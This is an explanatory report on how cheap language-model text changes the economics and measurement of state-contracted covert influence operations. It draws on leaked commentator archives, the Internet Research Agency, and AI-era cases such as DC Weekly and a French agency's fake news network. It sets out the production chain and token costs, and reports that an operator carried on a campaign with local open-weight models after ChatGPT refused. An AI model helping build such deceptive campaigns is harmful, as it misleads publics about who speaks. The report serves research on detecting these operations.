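# How Cheap Generated Text Changes the Economics of State-Contracted Online Influence

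## What state-contracted influence is and how it is produced

In state-contracted online influence, a government pays people to post, comment and publish online while hiding its involvement. Some are officials, some work for marketing agencies, and others work at home for a fixed sum per comment. They write comments on news stories, posts under the names of invented citizens and articles credited to invented experts, and occasionally they create an entire fake institution. Governments used to pay for the hours people spent writing this text. Language models, programs that write fluent text on request, now produce it for very little money, and researchers disagree about the effects.

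The broader term, influence operation, means an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition, covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who study Russian campaigns at Clemson University, argue in an interview (Jackson and Hendrix, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, 2026) that an operation may aim to change what people talk about without changing their beliefs. The narrower definition leaves out operations of this kind.

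The text of an influence operation need not be false to meet the definition. The Russian accounts that OpenAI banned in the 2026 case were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, much of it real scholarship. The deception was about who had assembled the collection and why. Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* proposes judging operations by the transparency of their origins, the quality of their content and their calls to action. Only transparency determines whether something is an influence operation as defined here, while the other two criteria help assess how much harm it does.

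Transparency also distinguishes open state media from influence operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a text written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that appeared word for word on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet. Readers could see whose account it was, so that post alone is ordinary state publicity. The same group of cases also involved deceptive amplification and Telegram channels that disguised where stories came from, and those activities do count as influence operations. Political advertising differs in a similar way, since the buyer pays for space and normally puts a name to the message. An advertisement belongs to an influence operation when a state buys it through a front.

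### Employees, agencies and freelancers

The client is the state body that commissions and pays for the work, and the contractor is the firm or freelancer that carries it out. Economists call them principal and agent, and have long studied what goes wrong when the principal cannot observe the agent's effort. Democracies are potential clients too. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported US interest in acquiring machine-learning technology for propaganda campaigns overseas.

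Published cases vary in how strong the evidence about the client is, so each needs a label. An operation is state-directed if evidence ties the work to a state body. It is state-linked if its people, origin or content connect it to a state but nobody has documented an order or a payment. It is commercial with an unknown client if a business does the work and the payer has not been identified.

A state can use its own employees to run influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, associated with Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to edit status reports on state-directed "cyber special operations". OpenAI inferred from those reports that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. These figures rest largely on the operators' paperwork, though investigators found online traces that matched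 parts of it. In another state-directed case, Anthropic found three Iranian state propaganda institutions using Claude. One of them ran a content factory with dozens of activists and paid for promotion on more than 100 channels, so an in-house operation may still pay for distribution.

Hiring an agency puts a company between the state and the public. The Moscow firm Social Design Agency is a well-known contractor. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) reports that a marketing firm working for the Israeli government more recently created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank (state-directed). The institute published more than 100 reports in little over a week, none with a byline. The apparent purpose was chatbot seeding, which means publishing material so that search engines and AI chatbots pick it up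 and repeat it. Sellers also look for clients. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network (state-linked), had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed customers, and the most ambitious of the related plans had an annual budget of up to $600,000.

Agencies in turn hire freelancers, whose clients are the hardest to trace. OpenAI traced part of a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, to a for-hire operator in Pakistan. The operator's instructions required 20 posts a day from every fake account and a daily progress update. Anthropic found a marketer in Kenya using Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with the same template the marketer used for retail brands. Both cases are commercial and the clients are unknown, so they show how this piecework is done but are not evidence that a state bought it.

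### The production chain

Suppose a country's foreign ministry wants to turn the public in a neighboring country against a treaty that would open a port to a rival's navy. The ministry hires a communications agency for three months. The contract sets a quota of 6,000 comments a month. An official and the agency's account manager then agree on themes, including rising rents near the port and the loss of national independence.

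Twelve freelancers each write 25 a day for 20 working days to produce the 6,000 comments, and a translator puts them into the neighbours' language. Someone also has to obtain 300 inauthentic accounts, meaning accounts that misrepresent who runs them. Each needs a phone number or email address, a profile photo, a plausible history and a replacement when a platform suspends it. The freelancers then post the comments under news stories, and the agency pays the owner of a popular Telegram channel to post the best lines. The agency's staff monitor which threads draw replies and which accounts have vanished.

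At the end of the month, the agency sends a report with a count of items, the total views and flattering screenshots. The official, who does not read the neighbours' language, checks that the count has reached 6,000, approves the invoice and passes the numbers to his minister. Neither man learns the campaign's reach, the number of real people who saw the material, because the total includes views from the agency's own accounts.

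A language model can now do part of every step. In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported on operators who handed nearly every step to agents, which are programs in which a model operates software by itself. The campaigns were crude, but hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts.

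| Step | What a model can do | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Draft and translate proposals and budgets | Rybar's service list, state-linked (OpenAI) |
| Themes | Propose messages, personas and schedules | Iranian institutions' campaign plans, state-directed (Anthropic) |
| Writing and translation | Nearly all of it | Kenyan batches of 50 tweets, commercial with an unknown client (Anthropic) |
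| Accounts | Write profiles; as an agent, register accounts | Iranian and Chinese campaigns, state-directed on US officials' account (Frenkel and colleagues) |
| Distribution | Post and coordinate messages, without supplying an audience | The same Iranian and Chinese campaigns (Frenkel and colleagues) |
| Monitoring | Summarise channels and replies | Burke Institute operator's requests for Russian summaries, state-linked (OpenAI) |
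| Report to the client | Write and polish it | Chinese "cyber special operations", state-directed (OpenAI) |

The table lists what is possible, but actual use varies widely. In the Burke Institute case, ChatGPT produced promotional posts and a few logos, while the website that gave the operation its substance came from elsewhere. Models also can't generate an audience. A Rybar-linked user obtained seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. One drew more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another drew 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

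### What a language model is and how operators pay for it

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. It processes text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Individual users often pay a flat monthly subscription, while customers who connect their own software usually pay per million tokens, with a higher price for the text the model writes than for the text they send. Suppose the port campaign orders its comments in batches of 50, with 1,000 tokens of instructions per batch and 60 tokens per comment. A month's 6,000 comments then require 120,000 input tokens and 360,000 output tokens. At invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the bill is $0.24 plus $3.60, or $3.84. The true cost could be several times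 higher, because many models also generate intermediate reasoning that developers bill as output, and the agency will discard some comments, but it would still be tiny compared with twelve people's wages.

A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set in training, and run it without the developer's supervision. The operator then pays for machines and electricity instead of tokens. The Chinese law-enforcement case involved both kinds. In October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. Later that month the same user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, already under way without ChatGPT. The user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of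 Chinese open-weight models, running on local machines. OpenAI and Anthropic see mainly what happens on their own services, so the public record over-represents hosted models and operators who got caught.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which influence operations researcher Ben Nimmo published with the Brookings Institution in 2020 and explained again in a 2022 Carnegie Endowment essay. The rating depends on how many platforms carry the material and how many communities see it. Platforms include newspapers and celebrities as well as social media, and a community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source.

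A Category One operation stays on one platform and in one community, like a ring of automated accounts that only repost each other. A Category Two operation either spreads across several platforms but stays in its original community, or reaches several communities on a single platform. The state-linked Russian operation Secondary Infektion was usually in Category Two, because it posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums but most got no response. A Category Three operation spreads through several communities on several platforms. The state-linked Chinese operation Spamouflage reached Category Three in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its posts.

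An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media repeat its material uncritically. In 2017, for example, the Los Angeles Times embedded two tweets from the Internet Research Agency, a state-linked Russian company that ran fake American accounts. An operation reaches Category Five when celebrities, including politicians, repeat its material. Secondary Infektion reached this level when Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presented documents it had leaked. Category Six requires an effect on policy, diplomacy or events in the street, or a credible risk of one. For example, Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the Indian Chronicles network, whose client is unknown.

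The scale measures how far an operation's material spreads, not whether it changes opinions. Nimmo writes only of potential impact, because seeing the material makes a response possible but does not guarantee one. The categories also do not rank operations by audience size. OpenAI put the Rudnev campaign at the low end of Category Four because Argentine news sites had run some of its articles, although its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. Rybar ranked lower, at the top of Category Three, even though its main Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers.

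Raters also apply the categories differently. Anthropic gave Category Three to an operation that it tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates (state-directed), because it ran on several social media platforms. By Nimmo's definition, an operation on several platforms without a breakout is Category Two. Some operations also don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues for a separate measure for operations that work by building relationships or settling into a community, where a low rating could hide a success.

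### Three views and four questions

On the volume view, cheap text leads to more posts, in more languages, from more operators, because writers' wages used to limit how much an operation could publish. A small contractor can fill quotas that once required a large staff, and governments that previously could not afford a campaign can now buy one.

On the quality view, generated text improves each item by making the language idiomatic, fitting the arguments to the reader, and avoiding repeated wording that would reveal a common source. An operation may then persuade more people or survive longer without publishing more.

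On the metrics view, contractors use cheap text mainly to game metrics, raising the measured number without raising what it was meant to measure. The client gets fuller and better-looking reports, but hardly any more real people see the material.

In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues expected both larger campaigns and more credible messages, and thought propaganda firms for hire would become more important. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, also argues that AI can raise quantity and quality together, but considers the effect on public opinion unsettled. So the views can all be partly true, and the dispute is over which effect is larger.

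They disagree on four questions. The first is how much of an operation's cost is text, because free text cannot multiply output if accounts and distribution take most of the budget. The second is what clients can check, because a ministry that can count real readers has little reason to pay for padding. The third is whether operations become easier or harder to detect. Varied wording removes a clue that investigators have relied on, but a larger output gives them more to find. The fourth is whether more people see the material and whether they then think or talk differently.

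## How paid commentators were organised, paid and counted before language models

Before language models, paid commentators did the writing. They posted comments for a state without saying so, either for money or because their job required it. Outsiders know how some of these workforces ran because insiders leaked emails and accounts, prosecutors obtained company records, and former employees gave interviews. The details still matter because a language model can replace the commentator without replacing the manager who counts the comments.

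### Civil servants in Zhanggong

The most complete records come from a state-directed operation in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the Chinese province of Jiangxi. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the district's Internet Propaganda Office. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, identified 2,341 emails in this disorderly archive of screenshots, spreadsheets and attachments. They found the text of commentators' posts in 1,208 of the emails and extracted 43,757 posts.

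The posts were in the emails because commentators sent copies to the propaganda office to claim credit for finished assignments. The office then reported to offices above it. King and colleagues infer that the government monitored its commentators only through this self-reporting. This was a weak check because about 30% of the posts came with neither a link nor a description of the site, so a superior who had only the email could not have confirmed that they had appeared.

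Reports could reach higher levels of government within hours. After the 2013 riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the district office sent out an email at 5:30 p.m. highlighting three popular posts about Xinjiang. At 8:00 p.m. it told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. The city could not tell from that count whether anyone had stopped talking about the riots.

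Nearly all the commentators worked for the government. More than 200 government agencies contributed 99.3% of the posts, and King and colleagues could not identify the source of the remaining 281. The propaganda office wrote about a fifth of the total. The other agencies included the tax bureau, the sports bureau, the district court and township governments. The researchers looked for signs of automated posting and concluded that people had written the posts individually.

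They found no evidence that commentators were paid for each comment, or paid extra at all. They guess that commenting was part of the job or counted in performance reviews. The emails show people claiming credit, but not what they gained from it.

These officials mostly wrote bland posts. In a random sample of 200 leaked posts, the researchers found none that argued with the government's critics or taunted foreign countries. They estimated that about 80% of the whole archive was cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Commentators might have reported only their most loyal posts, so the researchers also collected 167,977 posts from 498 accounts named in the emails. These accounts were on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Among these posts, 51% were cheerleading and only 6% were argument. Many of the accounts also carried their owners' private opinions, so the difference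 does not prove that commentators had reported selectively.

### From one district to 448 million posts

The same study produced the widely quoted estimate that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million social media posts a year. King and colleagues reached it by scaling up from Zhanggong.

They began with the 30,215 leaked posts that fell within a single year. The archive clearly did not contain everything, so they needed to know how much was missing. They searched Weibo for accounts that had commented on or forwarded the district government's posts and had ten followers or fewer, a pattern typical of accounts that existed only for this work. They had evidence of 1,031 such accounts, and only 202 of them appeared in the archive. If the leaked share of posts matched the leaked share of accounts, the district's annual output was

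30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 ≈ 154,216 posts.

The district had roughly 290,000 internet users, which gives 0.531 posts per user. The researchers applied that rate to Jiangxi's urban and rural internet users and estimated 10.65 million posts for the province. They divided this by Jiangxi's 14.68 million internet users to get 0.7255 posts per user, then multiplied by China's 617.58 million users to reach 448 million posts.

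The last two steps are inconsistent. The provincial total of 10.65 million assumes about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, but the next step divides by 14.68 million. Using the same number in both steps cancels out the provincial figure and gives a national estimate of 0.531 × 617.58 million, or about 328 million. Both estimates also assume that Zhanggong is typical, and the researchers note that its revolutionary history may make it unusual. The figure is best read as "hundreds of millions". Press coverage such as ChinaFile's *The Chinese Trolls Who Pump Out 488 Million Fake Social Media Posts* gave a higher number than the published paper.

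The researchers had better evidence for their method of recognising commentators. They wrote to accounts across China that fitted the pattern and asked, in flattering terms, whether the owner had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official name for this work. Of those who answered, 59% said yes, as did 57% of commentators already known from the leak, but only 19% of ordinary users. The response rate was only 6.5%, but the gap between commentators and ordinary users is large. The survey supports the identification of accounts but does not measure how many posts each one produced.

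### Fifty cents a post

Chinese internet users call these commentators the fifty-cent army because they supposedly earn half a yuan (about eight US cents) per post. King and colleagues call this rumour incorrect. Their evidence comes from a district propaganda office's emails, not payroll records, and supports only the narrower conclusion that this one district seems not to have paid per post.

Other places did pay by the post. Han (2015), in *Manufacturing Consent in Cyberspace*, drew on leaked instructions, official media reports, interviews with student commentators and several years of observing Chinese forums. Han traced the nickname to Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, where the Communist Party committee began hiring commentators in October 2004 for 600 yuan a month, about $88, plus 50 cents for each post. He found rates elsewhere as low as 10 cents. A party-building website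 in Hengyang, also in Hunan, capped payments at 100 yuan a month, or 200 posts at 50 cents each. Universities typically gave student commentators 200 to 300 yuan a month, and some government employees, like those in Zhanggong, got nothing extra.

Han considers payment per post the usual arrangement for part-time commentators, but King and colleagues doubt that it exists. Neither has payroll data for more than a few places. In both studies, commentators earned their reward by the post, whether it was money or credit with a superior.

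Hengyang is also the clearest example of a quota, a number of items that workers must produce in a set period. In 2008 the city's propaganda officials wanted a lively discussion of a campaign called "Liberate Thinking and Develop Hengyang" on a local public forum. On 26 September they ordered 1,000 replies to a single thread and divided the total among counties, districts and bureaus. On 9 October they issued an "Urgent Task" that required at least 60 contributions from each commentator before 15 October, or about ten a day. At least on paper, they also cared about quality, asking for comments of 100 to 500 words with concrete suggestions instead of empty talk. Each person was to use several pseudonyms.

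The thread ended with 1,115 replies, more than the 1,000 the officials wanted. Han found that 1,090 of them appeared between 22 September and 2 November. Nothing followed for eight days, then 23 arrived within an hour on the evening of 11 November, and two more came later. He saw little evidence that any member of the public had taken part, and much of the text had the same format and official vocabulary.

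Han attributes this result partly to the pay, which rewarded quantity, and partly to the commentators' intended audience. On the Hengyang party-building website, they replied to dry official reports with single words such as "good" or "support". Hardly any ordinary users visited the site, so Han concludes that the commentators were writing for their superiors. One of their managers, the deputy director of the city's information office, admitted that he had called commentators to an online interview with the local party secretary partly to win recognition from his own superiors.

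Some offices recorded more than the number of posts. In its 2009 report, Shanghai's Communist Youth League said that commentators from city agencies had posted or forwarded more than 200 posts during a series of local scandals, and that a news portal's commentary channel had accepted more than 20 of their comments. Acceptance by an editor is a slightly better measure than the number of posts, because someone outside the team has to approve the comment, but it doesn't show how readers responded.

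Han's other main example, comments on the 2013 corruption trial of the politician Bo Xilai, is weaker evidence. None of the 396 comments he examined under a news story directly criticised the trial or the regime, and accounts in different provinces posted identical sentences. That pattern is suspicious, but King and colleagues object that recognising commentators by their official-sounding prose relies on intuition. The Hengyang case does not rely on it, because the orders survive and the replies match them.

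### Police orders for accounts

By 2021, Chinese local governments were also contracting private firms to run large social media campaigns, whereas earlier efforts had relied on paying individuals to post (Bailey 2021, *China Information Operations Newsletter*). The contracts were supposed to "tell China's story well", a slogan that leaves the contractor a good deal of freedom.

In May 2021 the Shanghai police posted notices inviting technology firms to bid for "public opinion management". The New York Times published an investigation of these and other procurement documents that December. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of the investigation, the supplier had to provide fake profiles and post content on several platforms. It also had to supply about 300 accounts a month on foreign platforms such as Twitter and Facebook, ready for the police to use "at any time".

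In a second document from the same month, Shanghai police offered a technology firm $1,500 for each investigation of an overseas account, according to a summary by the Indian research group CCAS. The money was for surveillance rather than inauthentic accounts or posts, but the police used the same kind of contract, with a fixed sum for each unit that both sides could count. In 2020, police in Gansu province graded bidders partly on how well they could analyse Twitter accounts, including their tweets and follower lists.

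A client can check an order for accounts more easily than an order for comments in a language it may not read. An officer can log in to 300 accounts and confirm that they work, but working accounts may have no real followers.

### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a state-linked organisation in St Petersburg, had its commentators work shifts in an office. Its main funder was Concord, a pair of related companies controlled by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Concord held Russian government contracts, but the US prosecutors who charged the agency in 2018 did not describe an order from a state body.

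Descriptions of the quotas come from people who worked or looked for work there. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Natalya Lvova answered an advertisement for an "internet operator" in 2013 and found a team whose members each had to write around 100 comments a day, mostly about Russian politics. Davies (2017) reported a former employee's recollection of 12-hour shifts and about 200 comments and 20 news posts a day. He said "we", so the figures could be for one person or a team. If they were for one person, he wrote a comment roughly every three and a half minutes, without allowing any time for the news posts.

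Accounts of the workplace agree more closely than the numbers do. Savchuk, in *My life as a troll*, describes a large modern building on Savushkina Street where she worked for two months from January 2015. People and computers filled every room, and the work seemed to go on around the clock. Marat Burkhard, interviewed in RFE/RL's *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All*, recalled closed curtains and a rule against going out on the street during the day. These accounts come from people who left, several of them in order to expose the place.

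The agency paid salaries, and RFE/RL reported that many professional trolls earned more than the Russian average. Accounting documents that hackers leaked in 2014 listed about 500 employees and spending of about $1 million a month, according to Meduza's *Translators, psychologists, and inventors* (2018). That is about $2,000 a month per employee, but the money presumably also covered rent, equipment and managers, so the typical wage was probably less. Bonuses took up less than 2% of the monthly budget in September 2016, or about one million of more than 73 million rubles (over $1.25 million), according to the full indictment reproduced in the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*. Prosecutors did not specify what an employee had to do to earn one.

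Prigozhin's companies watched the spending closely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Elena Khusyaynova, the chief accountant, describes itemised budgets that she sent to Concord roughly every month, with lines for office rent, garbage disposal, proxy servers, purchased posts and advertising. Actual spending was about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. These totals covered all of what staff called Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and the European Union, so they overstate the cost of the American campaign by an unknown but probably large amount. The budgets for the first half of 2018 included more than $10 million in proposed spending, of which only about $60,000 was for Facebook advertisements.

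The American operation had more than 80 employees by July 2016. According to the indictment, employees called specialists worked day and night shifts matched to American time zones and received lists of American holidays. Managers tracked the size of the audience for the specialists' pages and the likes, comments and other reactions, as well as the specialists' output. They checked that posts looked like the work of real Americans and told specialists how to improve. They also gave guidance on the mix of text, graphics and video, and on how many accounts to run. These are prosecutors' allegations, but the indictment quotes from the agency's internal reviews.

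The agency kept counting posts. In September 2016 a reviewer criticised the specialist who ran the agency's Facebook group "Secured Borders" for a "low number of posts dedicated to criticizing Hillary Clinton" and demanded more. Many of the agency's groups had attracted hundreds of thousands of followers, so managers had plenty of information about how people reacted, but they still found it useful to count posts on the assigned subject.

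The agency's two kinds of work differed largely because of where the text appeared. Someone who runs a Facebook page can see its followers and their reactions, but someone who comments under other people's news stories sees much less, and so does their manager. Counting comments was therefore the obvious way to supervise commenters, even if the agency might have preferred another measure.

### Agencies in the Philippines and day rates in Kenya

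In the Philippines, campaigns for politicians ran through several layers of private contractors. Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes interviewed people at different levels of this business for *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018). Advertising and public relations executives designed the campaigns, often alongside ordinary work for consumer brands. They brought in influencers, including anonymous ones who ran popular pages and accounts. At the lowest level, operators of fake accounts posted from prepared scripts to make the campaign look popular. *Architects of Networked Disinformation* does not name the clients, so this report classes the cases as commercial with an unknown client.

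The executives judged influencers by the shares and reactions they attracted, and account operators by the number of posts and comments they delivered. An operator's comments under an influencer's post would also raise the influencer's numbers, so operators could improve the results of the influencers above them without bringing in any new readers.

Kenyan organisers used a simpler arrangement, working commercially for an unknown client. *Inside the Shadowy World of Disinformation for Hire in Kenya* (2021), by Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo for the Mozilla Foundation, investigated Twitter campaigns against judges and activists who had opposed a package of constitutional changes. Organisers assembled participants in WhatsApp groups, gave them hashtags and material to post, and told them when to start. Participants reported earning roughly $10 to $15 for three campaigns in a day, or about $3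 to $5 per campaign.

The aim was to get the hashtag onto Twitter's list of trending topics. Organisers did not need to count each person's tweets, because anyone could see on Twitter whether the hashtag was trending. The contractor did not control the list, so it was a stronger test than the contractor's own tally. It could still mislead the payer, because the hired accounts produced much of the activity that put the hashtag there.

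### What the quotas had in common

| Case | Employment | Pay basis | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhanggong, 2013–14, state-directed (King and colleagues) | Government employees with other duties | No sign of extra pay | Posts reported to the propaganda office |
| Changsha, from 2004, state-directed (Han) | Commentators hired by the party committee | Monthly base plus 50 cents a post | Posts |
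| Hengyang forum campaign, 2008, state-directed (Han) | Commentators under local government bodies | Not documented for this campaign | 1,000 replies in total; later at least 60 per person |
| Shanghai police, 2021, state-directed (Daily Caller News Foundation) | Private company | Procurement contract; price per account unknown | About 300 accounts a month |
| Internet Research Agency comment teams, 2013–15, state-linked (GIJN, Davies) | Office staff | Salary | About 100 comments a day per person; about 200 in a second account, possibly for a team |
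| Internet Research Agency's American operation, 2016, state-linked (BBC) | Office staff on day and night shifts | Salary, with some bonuses | Posts by subject, audience size and reactions |
| Philippine campaigns, commercial with an unknown client (Ong and Cabañes) | Agency executives, influencers and account operators | Mostly by project | Reactions for influencers; posts and comments for operators |
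| Kenyan hashtags, commercial with an unknown client (Madung and Obilo) | Freelancers recruited through WhatsApp | About $10 to $15 a day | A place on the trending list |

Clients and managers set numerical targets under almost every form of employment, but most of them didn't pay by the piece. Some commentators in Changsha were paid per comment, as in the fifty-cent story, which gave them a reason to keep writing. A salaried commentator in St Petersburg had to write a hundred comments a day to stay out of trouble, but earned nothing extra for writing more.

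A tool that writes comments in seconds would give commentators who are paid per comment a reason to produce as many as possible, up to any cap on earnings. Those with a fixed quota would have a reason to finish early instead, so the operation would publish more only if a manager noticed and raised the quota.

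## The case that cheap text mainly increases volume

On the volume view, managers do raise the quota, or new operators appear who could never have afforded a staff of writers. The argument has three premises:

1. The cost of writing limited how much influence operations published.
2. Language models have cut that cost.
3. Operators gain from publishing more.

If all three are true, operations will publish more. Goldstein and colleagues made this case in January 2023, drawing on a workshop they held in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out.

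Few people dispute that models make writing cheaper. The imaginary port campaign could generate its 6,000 monthly comments for about four dollars. But writing may not have been what limited output. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that a team of 400 at the Internet Research Agency (state-linked), the usual example of the old costs, published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups at the height of the 2016 American campaign. That is two and a half items per person per week, at an organisation where commenters had quotas of about 100 comments a day. Most of the 400 probably worked on other audiences, but even the 80 or so employees of the American operation would have averaged only about a dozen items a week each, so work other than writing must have taken up their time. They also had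 images to make, personas to maintain and pages to run.

Operators could want more text for several reasons. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Older campaigns exploited this by pasting the same message repeatedly, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that a model could reword the message each time. Operators may also want to crowd out a conversation, in which case it hardly matters whether anyone believes the posts. Those running a fake newspaper also need enough articles to make the site look real.

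### DC Weekly before and after AI

The best measurement of a change in output comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a state-linked Russian operation. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023. The site had a professional template, a staff of fictional journalists and a constant supply of new articles. It helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one story, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Most of the other articles were filler from real outlets, which made the site look like a working newspaper to anyone who came to read about the yachts.

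Before the exposure, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected a nearly complete record of the site's posts. In *Generative propaganda*, they analysed the 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023, an average of about 94 a day.

Until 20 September 2023, every story was copied from a small group of other sites, mainly the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The operators changed little except the name of the original outlet. From that day on, the wording was new. Searches for phrases from the articles found nothing, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets had published the same day. The sources also changed, to mainly Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day carried a notice crediting OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Others contained leftover text from the model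 that mentioned its instructions, such as to favour Republicans and Donald Trump, or gave a score for the importance of the source article. The operators were apparently using the model to choose stories as well as rewrite them.

After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so to avoid inflating the increase, the researchers compared the AI period with the busier months before that.

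They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of subjects. For each period they fitted a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, with 28 topics. It assigns each article proportions p₁ to p₂₈, which add up to one, and from these they calculated the article's entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

An article entirely on one topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues describe this as almost a doubling, but it is an increase of 55%. Average entropy is also an odd measure of a site's breadth because it measures how mixed each article is, so a site with 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would score 0.

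The change of sources is better evidence. Until September the operators relied on a few hyperpartisan sites that covered a narrow range of subjects, and afterwards they also drew on mainstream and Russian-language reporting. The researchers used a second model to score how strongly each article matched a given subject. Between June and October 2023, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The increase remained after they controlled for discussion of Israel and Ukraine, so the October 7 attack on Israel does not fully explain it. The increase may just reflect what Fox News covers. Wack and colleagues accept that the shift could have been an unplanned result of adopting AI.

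To see whether quality had fallen as output rose, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine at random from each period and tested them on American adults, 880 of whom were included in the analysis. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both cases. The older articles were copied from professional partisan writers, so the test compared the model's output with their work, not with writing by the operation's own staff.

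The study is a limited test of the volume view because it compares one site before and after it began using AI, without a similar site that kept copying for comparison. The operation could have hired people or received new orders in the same month, and the researchers say they cannot rule out other internal changes. They also had no information on production costs.

DC Weekly's text was already free before it used AI, because it copied articles from other sites. Copying takes less work than having a model rewrite an article, so savings on writers cannot explain why output more than doubled. More likely, the operators had been short of suitable articles to steal. Copying only works if the original already has the right slant, and few sites publish such material. A model can add that slant to almost any news story, translate stories from Russian, and help select them. If this explanation is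 right, AI did raise output, but the premise that wages had been limiting it is wrong for this site.

We also learn little from the increase about the fabricated stories that the site existed to spread, because the count combines them with the filler. Cheap filler may matter more when an operation has to start over. After the BBC's report, the same operation quickly set up several more sites that posed as local American news outlets and worked the same way.

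### Operation Overload and the LKM network

Operation Overload produces forgeries in the names of real people and news organisations. Several groups, including Microsoft and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, have linked it to the Russian government. Researchers found 230 separate items from July 2023 to June 2024, according to Briefly's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, and 587 from the eight months starting in September 2024, according to Reader Supported News's version of the same article. The monthly average rose almost fourfold, from about 19 to about 73.

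The researchers, from the Finnish software company Check First and the London nonprofit Reset Tech, attributed the increase to free consumer AI tools, which helped the operators make several items pushing the same story. Their count is an imperfect measure of output, because people who have followed a campaign for longer may also find more of it. The forgeries include doctored media as well as writing, so cheap text cannot explain the whole increase.

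CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* records a campaign aimed at media organisations and fact-checkers that has sent its targets more than 700 emails since September 2024. Volume is useful to this campaign even without a large public audience, because every forgery that a fact-checker investigates takes up working time.

Output has grown in other campaigns too. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which reviews seven operations, most of them state-linked, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production while content quality stayed low.

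LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran a network that shows how much a contractor can build from nothing. The operation was commercial, and its client is unknown. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to the agency, along with a matching X account for each and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the stories. The agency registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. Its software sent Claude requests in a fixed format, with exact character limits and three or four links to other articles on the same site, to improve the site's search ranking. The network published at least 8,913 articles, or roughly 127 per site, in about 20 languages.

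Some of these were versions of a single news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, while others added politics to stories that had none. On 11 September 2025, several sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Anthropic saw signs that one or more customers had an interest in that conflict, but could not identify them and found no evidence that any government was directing the work. Only 318 of the articles, fewer than 4%, were about Congo. The rest may have served other customers or, like the filler on DC Weekly, made the sites look real.

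Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic placed the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. But Anthropic shut down the new network's access before it had built an audience, so the poor results don't show how 70 established sites would have performed.

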